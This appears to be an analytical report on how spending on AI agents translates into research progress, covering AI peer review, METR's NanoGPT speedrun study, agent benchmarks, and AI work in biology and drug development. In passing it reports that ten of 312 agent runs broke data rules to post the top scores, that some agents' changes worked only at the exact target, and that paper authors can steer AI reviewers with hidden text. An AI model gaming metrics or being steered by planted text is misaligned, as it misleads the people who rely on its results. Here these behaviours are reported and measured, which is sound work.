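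In the NeurIPS test, the agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. They also responded to serious criticism by adding caveats when they should have rethought the research, partly because the AI reviews listed the worst faults alongside many minor ones.

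Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would, because similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose 265 of 530 candidates are flawed and each AI reviewer misses 30% of the flawed ones. One reviewer would let through about 80 flawed papers. If nine reviewers made their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given flawed paper would be 0.3⁹, or about 0.002%, so almost none would get through. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges shared so many errors that they were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Two independent reviewers would both miss 9% (0.3²) of the flawed papers, letting through about 24.

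In this example, 24 flawed papers among nearly 300 accepted might be tolerable in a field where people retest results before relying on them, but much less so where later work builds directly on each result. The Purdue researchers had one company's model check work from another's to reduce shared mistakes. This helps but does not make the reviewers independent. Models also tend to overrate their own output, and authors can manipulate model reviewers with text hidden in a paper.

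Gusev and Bernal Neira propose measuring how good AI review is by having experts check a random sample of the claims agents have accepted. If 100 sampled claims are all sound, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Checking them at three days each takes 300 working days, whether the agents have accepted a thousand claims or a hundred thousand. The human work would no longer grow with the output, so compute could become the limit again.

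But the audit has to be repeated whenever the models change, and new models can arrive in less time than one person would need to check 100 claims. Checking a sample of ten takes only 30 days, but even if all ten are sound, the error rate could still be as high as 26%. Importance is harder to audit than correctness, because it can take years to see whether other researchers use a result.

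## Machine-learning experiments: what a larger budget buys

In machine learning, a computer can do much of the checking. An agent that claims to have found a faster way to train a model can test the claim by training one and timing it, so nobody has to read an argument for it. But each check is a training run that uses compute, and because the timing varies from run to run, one check is rarely enough. A research budget in this field therefore has to cover both the agent's reasoning and the experiments that test its ideas.

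In July 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study that counts both costs in dollars and compares them with the cost of getting the same result from people.

### What people pay for a one percent speedup

The study uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to predict unseen text at a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. All entrants use eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, but they can change almost everything in the training program. Each record builds on the code of the one before. An earlier analysis by METR (2026) counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

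The contest's model is tiny by current standards. Some of the tricks that speed up its training would not help with a large model, but others do. Contestants invented a training method called Muon for the third record, and developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

To estimate the cost of human research, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussion. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records with known hours. Multiplying by 1.58 to correct for this gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

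That price barely changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In Jones's equation for research, this means β was close to zero, so ideas were not becoming noticeably harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

The estimate is rough and probably low. It leaves out the work behind published ideas that contestants borrowed and the time they spent thinking about the contest in general. One of the two interviewed contributors put his general thinking at about 500 hours over a year, which adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records. That is more than the 24 hours the two spent on an average record. The estimate also leaves out computing bills, but these were small. One of the two told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, less than a tenth of the value of their time.

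### Six agents on the same task

METR then ran six models as agents, ranging from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, had access to 32 H100s, and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, whereas they are the smaller share when humans do the work. METR thinks its setup is part of the reason, because it kept all the chips available the whole time and the agents ran more experiments than they needed.

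The speedups recorded in the agents' logs were also larger than the real ones, because a search that keeps the best of many noisy measurements tends to keep the lucky ones. If an agent tries 100 versions of the program that are all as fast as the original, and each measured time has a random error of about 0.2%, the best of them will typically look about 0.5% faster. METR therefore took every version recorded as an improvement and reran it at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, which means they were only noise. Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

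The contest's maintainer reviewed these two models' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. The acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favorite was a faster way of loading the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying the step times in its own logs. Some rejected changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, worked only near that exact target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful than human work for training other models. METR's scale gives a speedup from Muon the same credit as an equal speedup from a better-tuned schedule, so the comparison may overrate the agents.

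### Where the cost curves cross

METR sums up each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent gets more for the money, and above it people do. If people pay $2,500 for each 1%, a budget of x dollars buys them a speedup of x ÷ 2,500 percent. Suppose an agent's gain levels off at 1.2%. The two curves cross where:

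x ÷ 2,500 = 1.2, so x = $3,000

With $1,000, people would gain 0.4%, so an agent that had already reached 1.2% would be far ahead. With $10,000, people would gain 4%, while the agent would still be at 1.2%.

The crossing point doesn't depend on how much the agent spent to reach its ceiling. An agent that reached 1.2% for $500 and one that needed $2,500 both have a horizon of $3,000. Cheaper chips would therefore make the agent cost less to run without extending its horizon. METR draws much the same conclusion from the measured curves, finding that a more efficient setup would lower the cost but probably not raise the maximum speedup.

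GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0. The other four models ranged from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Opus 4.8 at $3,300. At METR's wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, while people have put roughly 1,650 hours into the contest. If only the changes acceptable to the maintainer counted, the horizons of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would fall to at most about $2,000 and $1,150.

Because the human price is so uncertain, METR repeated the calculation with prices of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%. Each resulting horizon also gives a point on the agent's own conversion curve, because the agent's gain at the crossing equals what people would have achieved for the same money.

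| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Implied gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | Implied gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Both models' gains have an elasticity to spending of about 0.7 between the top two rows, which is not far from proportional, but below 0.1 between the bottom two. GPT-5.5's gain barely grew when its spending quadrupled from $2,300 to $9,400. The $14,400 for Opus 4.8 is more than METR's planned budget, so that point is presumably based on the assumption that the gain stays flat after the run ended.

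Each curve follows one run of one model as its spending grows, instead of comparing separate runs started with different budgets. METR points out in a review of such measures that someone who expects to work for a day will choose a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week. An agent told at the start that it had only $1,000 might have done better than these agents had by the time they had spent $1,000.

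The expenditure horizon will also become less useful as agents improve. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. Before then, the curves may run almost parallel, so a slightly better agent or a slightly different estimate of human costs could move the horizon by thousands of dollars.

### Why running the agent again adds less

An agent that outperforms a person on a budget of $1,000 may not outperform ten such people when it is run ten times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this by comparing the agent and the person to a robot and a person picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and quick but can reach only the low branches. Once it has cleared them, more robots of the same height can't reach any more apples, while the person keeps picking slowly towards the top.

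In their model, the share of apples left on the tree is:

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find remaining apples. The left-hand term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the right-hand term covers the high ones, which only people can pick. With no spending on people, the high apples go unpicked and the agents' harvest cannot exceed λ.

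Suppose there are 100 apples and the agent can reach 20 of them. Each $1,000 spent on the agent finds half of the low apples that are left, and each $1,000 spent on people finds 3% of all the apples that are left. Working alone, each would pick:

| Budget | Agent | People |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | 10 | 3 |
| $2,000 | 15 | 6 |
| $4,000 | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| $7,000 | 19.8 | 19.2 |
| $14,000 | 20 | 35 |

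The agent's expenditure horizon in this example is just above $7,000. The agent finds ten apples with its first $1,000, five with the next $1,000 and 2.5 with the next. A new copy of the agent would do no better, because the apples it could reach would already be gone. When spending doubles from the horizon, people end up with nearly twice as many apples, while the agent has hardly any more.

A buyer who can hire both should switch from the agent when the next dollar would yield as many apples either way, which in this example happens after about $2,400. That point comes well before the agent's horizon, which is based on the totals the two would reach separately.

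More compute for the same model only brings it closer to its ceiling. A better model can reach higher branches, so Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation to bring a quick jump in progress, followed by diminishing returns until the next one. They also predict that an agent will gain more on a tree that no other agent has picked. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a training program over two days. It kept about 20 and reduced training time by around 11%, though Karpathy had already tuned the program himself. METR's agents gained far less from a program that dozens of people had worked on for two years, with some help from AI. The two cases fit the prediction, but they differ in too many ways to be a clean test.

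Past records are a poor guide to what an agent can achieve. In an earlier analysis, METR found four records that credited both an AI system and a person, and judged all of the AI-assisted changes useful but fairly shallow. The analysis gives no figures for the compute behind them or for failed attempts. The ideas were also much like those in a typical recent record set by a person, so these four cases cannot show that AI systems find only shallow ideas.

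The model's main simplification is its clean line between high and low apples. A new architecture invented by a person usually needs a lot of tuning, so one high apple can put several new ones within the agent's reach. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this but don't model it. The model also leaves out people who use agents as assistants, an arrangement METR thinks could outperform either people or agents working alone. The flattening of an autonomous agent's curve therefore doesn't limit what the same compute could achieve in a laboratory that uses both people and agents.

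### Longer reasoning

METR's agents chose how to divide their money between reasoning and experiments, so their results cannot separate the effect of spending more on one from the effect of spending more on the other. *TasteVal* separates the two. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets their results, while a separate agent, which is the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, and the model can generate any number of tokens within a 120-hour limit.

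The score is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert on a task needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given result and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind provided the human results.

Claude Opus 5's multiplier rose with longer reasoning. Moving to the most demanding of the four settings multiplied it by 1.38 and raised the total cost by 53%. These point estimates imply an elasticity of about 0.8, much higher than at the end of METR's runs. But the comparison used only six tasks, and the 95% interval for the factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which allows any elasticity from slightly below zero to 1.8.

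The transcripts show possible ways that longer reasoning might reduce the experimentation needed. In the most demanding setting, Opus 5 often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment, along with the conditions under which it would cancel early. It also searched the literature more widely.

Longer reasoning is most valuable where experiments are expensive, as in training very large models. A factor of 1.38 reduces 40 hours of chip time to 29. *TasteVal* values an H100 at $2.50 an hour, so the saving with one chip is under $30, while the extra reasoning cost about $140 per attempt, judging by the reported costs. If the same experiments needed 100 chips, the saving would be $2,750 and the extra reasoning would still cost about $140.

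Extra reasoning also helps outside machine learning. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), *ASI-BENCH*, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 60 research projects from 11 sciences and had to choose its own methods. Raising its reasoning setting increased its average score from 40.9 to 51.6. But full written instructions for the method increased the score to 62.8 at the lower setting, about twice the improvement. Perhaps the extra reasoning helped largely by partly making up for the lack of a good plan.

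### More time and more experiments

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) directly tested the effect of more time. They took five papers from leading AI conferences, removed each paper's new method and asked agents to invent one that beat the older methods. An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 for reasoning on each run. It beat the best older method in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the original paper's method.

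Progress usually stopped after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues then resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, and the results did not improve. The agents spent the extra time on retries. Since the best runs probably had the least room to improve, an average run might have gained more from the extra time. Still, the test deliberately changed only the budget, so it provides better evidence than comparing runs that happened to last longer.

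The agents also did worse when they could run several experiments at once than when they ran them one after another. In one case an agent saw empty logs, concluded that three training jobs had failed and canceled them all after 52 minutes. Extra runs on the same task tended to repeat one another. More than 20 attempts at a task about learning without forgetting all used variations on one method, under different names.

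A shortage of ideas was only part of the problem. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave some agents the main idea behind the missing method, and most still failed to beat the older methods with it. For the NanoGPT contributors, finding a good idea was harder than making it work, which was usually quick. More compute will have different effects in the two cases. An agent with a good idea and faulty code gains little from a bigger cluster until it fixes the code.

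*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents use an experiment budget. On five tasks about training language models, the agents normally had three full-size test runs. In a second version, they could divide the compute for two of those runs among smaller models and shorter tests. The smallest model had 51 million parameters and the full-size one 345 million, so two full-size runs would take about as much compute as 13 runs of the smallest model on the same amount of text. A good researcher would expect this choice to help.

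Four of the five models did worse with it. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and still scored lower than before. The total compute was the same in both versions, so the test shows that those agents chose their experiments badly, but not whether a larger total would have helped.

In other tests, Lyu and colleagues varied the total budget. On easier tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found better methods when it made more proposals or had more rounds of experiments, but the gains soon leveled off. On a harder task, performance leveled off below that of the best human method. An evolutionary search, which keeps modifying the best programs so far, produced methods that did well in the settings available during the search but worse in a hidden one. So extra search can raise the measured score while making the research less useful.

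### Equal budgets, unequal results

Comparing runs that used different amounts of compute seems easier than running such tests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had the data for this comparison in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. Every run was allowed 18,000 seconds of processor time and 40 experiments, but the agents decided how much to use.

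Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka examined whether, within each pairing of a model and an agent program, runs that used more of the allowance scored higher. They label this analysis correlational, and it cannot show how extra compute affects scores. An agent with a promising idea may keep running experiments because they are going well, in which case success would cause the higher compute use. An agent that is stuck may also keep going, which would make extra compute look useless or even harmful. Comparing runs within a pairing removes differences between models but not these problems. *ResearchGym* reports a weak positive relation between resources and results across runs, which is open to the same problems. Garikaparthi and colleagues also extended particular runs on purpose, and the results of those extensions avoid them.

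The same data are much better evidence about the value of repeated attempts. The formula for independent proofs describes that value in mathematics, where an attempt succeeds or fails, but here each attempt produces a better or worse program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six pairings 52 times and calculated the result of making several attempts and keeping the best one that followed the rules. A program's score is the chance that it ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The original program scored 0.7148.

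| Attempts | Typical score of the best | Gain over the original program |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.0345 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.0378 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.0400 |

Ten times as many attempts raised the gain by about half, an elasticity of roughly 0.2. Most of this benefit came from protection against a bad run. Part of the gain was specific to the data, since only a third of it remained when the programs were applied to flights from a later year.

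A buyer who makes many attempts also needs to check for cheating. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, and they included the seven highest scores. Someone who picked ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the best would have about a 20% chance of keeping one of those seven. More attempts raise that chance unless someone first rejects the runs that broke the rules.

Scores varied more between identical runs of one pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. When two pairings with the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. METR's ranking of individual models deserves similar caution because it rests on one run of each. The gap between its two oldest models and its two newest is more convincing, because the old models showed no gain when the programs were rerun.

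### What newer models may have changed

These tests cover about a year of models, and some of their results are already out of date. *ResearchGym* mainly used GPT-5, with extra runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. *TasteVal* also tested GPT-5, and found that only 21% of that model's runs improved their chosen result in the last 10 of their 40 hours of chip time, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. A plateau after nine hours is therefore probably not typical of current models, although most of Fable 5.1's runs also gained nothing in those last 10 hours.

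The finding in *MLS-Bench* that agents spend their budgets poorly may also be out of date. Its agents used models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with at most 10,000 tokens for thinking. In *TasteVal*, where models also decide how to use a fixed amount of chip time, Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's study, is only 0.84.

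Opus 5.5 was also about 30 times cheaper than the experts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary and chips. A model that typically matches the experts' results for $282 must at least match them when both spend $9,123, so its expenditure horizon on these tasks is probably above $9,000. That doesn't mean it would do three times as well as Opus 4.8 on NanoGPT, because the *TasteVal* tasks were new, with plenty of easy improvements left, and each came with a quick and reliable score. Withholding the score roughly halved Opus 5's multiplier on four of the tasks, though the drop was not statistically clear.

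Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Diminishing returns can explain the difference. If doubling the chip time improves a result by only 15%, a model that produces a 15% better result in the same time counts as twice as efficient, so the multiplier can rise quickly while the results improve slowly. The slower trend is more relevant for estimating how much discovery a budget will buy.

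Newer models still rely on existing ideas. *TasteVal* used an AI system to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. It also found none among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' submissions had no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something like Muon.

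## Biology and medicine: research that needs physical experiments

A machine-learning experiment runs on chips, so a laboratory can finish it sooner by renting more of them. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, animals to respond and patients to recover or relapse. Computation can shorten the planning before these waits and the analysis after them. Its value to biology depends on how much of the total time planning and analysis take, and on whether better planning makes some experiments unnecessary.

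### From a strange pattern in DNA to a treatment

The gene-editing method CRISPR began in 1987, when researchers in Osaka noticed regularly spaced repeats in a gut bacterium's DNA that nobody could explain. In 2005 biologists searching DNA databases found that the stretches between such repeats matched viruses, which suggested that bacteria stored a record of past infections. Experiments on bacteria confirmed in 2007 that the system protects them from viruses, and by 2012 researchers could use one of its enzymes to cut DNA at a place they chose. Doctors gave the first sickle-cell patient CRISPR-edited cells in 2019, and British and American regulators approved the treatment, Casgevy, in late 2023.

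AI could have shortened parts of those 36 years. The 2005 discovery was essentially a database search, which an agent with the same data might do in an afternoon. But the main trial of Casgevy counted a treatment as successful if the patient went 12 months in a row without a severe pain crisis, and more computation could not have shortened those 12 months.

Drug companies usually start from a known target in the body, such as a protein involved in a disease. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) gives typical durations and success rates from that point onward.

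| Stage | Years | Chance of passing | What it mainly waits on |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Finding a compound that acts on the target | 1.0 | 80% | Computation and laboratory tests |
| Turning it into a promising series | 1.5 | 75% | Making and testing compounds |
| Improving the best compounds | 2.0 | 85% | Making and testing compounds |
| Preclinical safety studies | 1.0 | 69% | Animals |
| Phase I trials (safety) | 1.5 | 54% | Volunteers |
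| Phase II trials (first test of benefit) | 2.5 | 34% | Patients |
| Phase III trials (large test of benefit) | 2.5 | 70% | Patients |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | Regulators |
| Whole process | 13.5 | 4% | |

The first three stages take a third of the time. Chemists can plan much of that work on a computer, but they still have to make and test the compounds. From the animal studies on, computation mostly helps with choosing patients, analyzing data and writing documents.

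Suppose that computation could replace 30% of the total time and that the rest is fixed. If the computable part becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/k)

When the computable part runs ten times faster (k = 10), the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.37. With infinite compute, the factor is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and the 13.5 years fall to about 9.5. Increasing k beyond 10 can therefore save at most another five months.

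### What AI systems have contributed

Google's Co-Scientist, announced in February 2025, works at the start of this process. A scientist describes a research goal, and a group of agents proposes hypotheses, criticizes them and ranks them in a tournament. Google found that the hypotheses' ratings kept rising as the system ran longer, but those ratings came from the system's own tournament.

Researchers tested some of its ideas in the laboratory. Several existing drugs it suggested for a type of leukemia slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish, and some of its suggestions for liver scarring worked in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. People chose both diseases, and experts helped select the candidates.

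Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade working out an answer, which they had not yet published. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. New Scientist later reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the group that contained an important part of the answer. The comparison between ten years and two days is also misleading because much of the decade went into experiments, and without them nobody would have known that the top hypothesis was right.

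FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, used a system called Robin for more of the research cycle. Its researchers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, suggested drugs and experiments, and analyzed the results. People did the laboratory work. After a first round of tests, Robin suggested ripasudil, a drug already used in Japan for glaucoma, and the drug improved waste clearance in cultured cells. The project went from concept to submitted paper in about two and a half months. The drug would still need to work in patients, so the result belongs near the top of the table above.

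Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, makes the strongest claim about how research output grows with computation. Its Kosmos system (2025) takes a dataset and a goal, then alternates between analyzing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. Scientists who collaborated on the tests reported that the number of valuable findings grew linearly with the number of cycles, up to 20 cycles. That would be an elasticity of about 1, which is the value required for the comparison with coal to hold.

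The same collaborators supplied the questions and judged the value of the findings, and their judgment did not establish that the findings were true. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 21 of them wrong or unsupported. The errors were unevenly spread:

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85% |
| Claims from the literature | 28 | 82% |
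| Interpretation combining several results | 19 | 58% |

A biologist would want to test the interpretations next, and two in five of these failed. Three of the seven discoveries Edison highlights reproduced results that people had already reached but Kosmos had not seen. This is good evidence of competence, but it adds less new knowledge. Kosmos could keep producing findings at a steady rate partly because its data already existed. A dataset contains a limited number of findings, so the rate must eventually fall unless somebody runs more experiments.

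### An enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reported the laboratory's first result on 23 September. The company had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use them in many laboratory methods.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, examining more than 200,000 enzymes and narrowing about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. They processed about 210 million tokens, or about 1,000 per enzyme. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the search would have cost about $2,100, so the computation was probably cheap compared with running a laboratory.

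One agent noticed an array of repeated DNA beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, and report that each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long. Standard programs for searching sequence databases sort sequences by features specified beforehand, so they can miss a pattern nobody thought to specify. Agents are therefore well suited to this search, because they can read a large amount of raw data without tiring.

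According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme in one such virus, along with a neighboring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Anthropic's contribution was to recognize the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and a second gene.

People did all the laboratory work. They first reused data from a 2022 infection experiment and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and saw small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the preliminary results "don't demonstrate gene editing", as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s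 ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports. The work is roughly where the Osaka group's CRISPR research was in 1987, but with better tools available for the next step.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that the group had identified the sequences and their RNAs in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work. He disputes that they resemble CRISPR at all. He had used Claude extensively, and it had access to his thesis manuscript, shared laboratory folders and emails.

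Mestre says he has no proof that Anthropic used his data. He thinks it more likely that the company's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the agents towards them. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude recognizes the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Transcripts can show how an agent reached a result during a run, but they can't rule out that it had learned something relevant during training.

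If the agents worked independently, Mestre's account strengthens part of Anthropic's case, because a human group had judged the same pattern worth years of study. The 21 hours of computation would then have led to a rediscovery. If the agents had help from his work, computation deserves less of the credit, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

### Benjamin Jones's model

The fixed-share calculation treats research as a sequence of stages that each take a set time. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks instead how much progress a research budget buys. (He is not the Chad Jones whose equation describes how research gets harder.) His model divides research into many tasks. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do a share γ of them, and people do the rest.

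A parameter called θ sets how strongly the tasks limit one another. At θ = 1, a large gain on one task can fully make up for poor performance on another. At negative values, the weakest tasks count most. In his main example θ is −1, and a laboratory that spends its budget in the best way makes progress per dollar in proportion to:

1 / (γ√m + (1 − γ)√h)²

Here m is the cost of a unit of machine work and h the cost of a unit of human work. The effect of unlimited machine intelligence then follows in three steps:

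1. The share of the budget spent on machines, s, equals γ√m divided by the whole bracket.
2. If machines become infinitely productive, m falls to zero, and the bracket shrinks to 1 − s times its old size.
3. Progress per dollar therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)².

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labor, so Jones sets s to 1/3 and gets a factor of 2.25. The fixed-share formula would give 1.5. The extra factor of 1.5 arises because the laboratory can move the money it saves on machine tasks to the tasks that remain. A drug company could therefore run more trials at once and get more treatments for its budget, but each treatment would still need the same 12-month follow-up.

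| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Increase in progress per dollar |
|---|---:|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 1.44× |
| All the tasks machines do now | 2.25× |
| Those and a quarter of current human tasks | 4× |
| Those and 90% of current human tasks | 225× |

The difference between the last two rows matters most. In this example, a tenfold increase requires AI to take over slightly more than half of current human research tasks, no matter how well it performs them. Jones therefore expects very different results in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is cognitive, and in drug development, where much of the work is experimental.

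The choice of −1 has some support. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields and found that θ was negative in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. They measured θ by comparing teams of people, though, so AI and experiments could combine differently. Jones also argues from his own experience that his computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

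Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the limiting tasks "weak links", and their model of the whole economy also predicts only a slow acceleration. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers on individual tasks, so automation raises productivity by moving tasks from workers to the faster-improving machines. But Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

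These models are most useful for showing that anyone who expects very fast progress has to argue that AI will take over the remaining tasks or make them unnecessary. Otherwise, those tasks will limit progress even if AI is infinitely good at the others.

### Can better predictions replace experiments?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that something will limit the returns to intelligence. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five factors:

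- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and so do factories.
- Data may be missing, and intelligence can't fully make up for it.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow things down.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

He still expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that most bottlenecks loosen over time because a clever enough researcher finds ways around them. For instance, scientists may learn from cells in a dish what used to require an animal. He also thinks trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. More effective drugs would indeed need smaller trials, which are faster to recruit for. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of its size, so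 a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. But if the benefit takes a year to appear, the trial must still follow patients for at least that long.

Better predictions can also raise output without making any stage faster. By Paul and colleagues' figures, about 12% of drugs entering Phase I reach the market. If AI raised the Phase II success rate from 34% to 68%, that share would double, though companies would have to pay for twice as many Phase III trials. A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues found that drugs discovered with AI had passed Phase I at an unusually high rate of 80% to 90%. They had passed Phase II at about the ordinary rate of 40%, though that sample was very small. The results so far suggest that AI is better at designing molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body than at predicting which ones will help patients, though most of the gain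 would come from the second ability.

Protein design offers firmer evidence for Amodei's reply. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models produced 1,320 designs for 15 targets using specialist programs that protein engineers already use. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins and found 354 binders, a hit rate of 27%. Every target had at least one binder except a bacterial protein, for which all 90 designs failed.

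The usual hit rate is 10% to 15%, so a laboratory would normally have to test between 670 and 1,000 designs to get 100 binders. At a hit rate of 27%, it would need to test about 370, so computation has replaced real experiments here. The comparison is rough because the usual rate comes from other campaigns with other targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* also notes that Anthropic reported the results itself. Even if every design worked, each binder would still need one test, so computation can reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of seven to ten.

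Some of the figures suggest how output rises with compute. When the model Mythos Preview worked on all its targets in one session, with a limit of about 900 chip-hours per target, 27% of its designs bound to their targets. When each target had its own session and a limit of 2,500 chip-hours, 35% did. At face value, 2.8 times the compute gave 1.3 times the hit rate, an elasticity of about 0.3. But Anthropic reports only the limits, not the amounts used, and separate sessions also let the model concentrate on one target at a time, which may explain the whole improvement.

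Designing the binders took a day or two instead of weeks, but testing them in the laboratory still took weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug, and that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is the best test of whether computation can replace experiments on a large scale. Determining one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, because biologists have to purify the protein and then, often, grow it into a crystal and record how X-rays scatter from it. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have determined by experiment.

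AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. The archive's managers estimate that redoing an average structure would cost roughly $100,000, so reproducing the training data would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also relies on databases of related protein sequences from many species. Computation made each new prediction almost free, but only after half a century of experiments had supplied the data.

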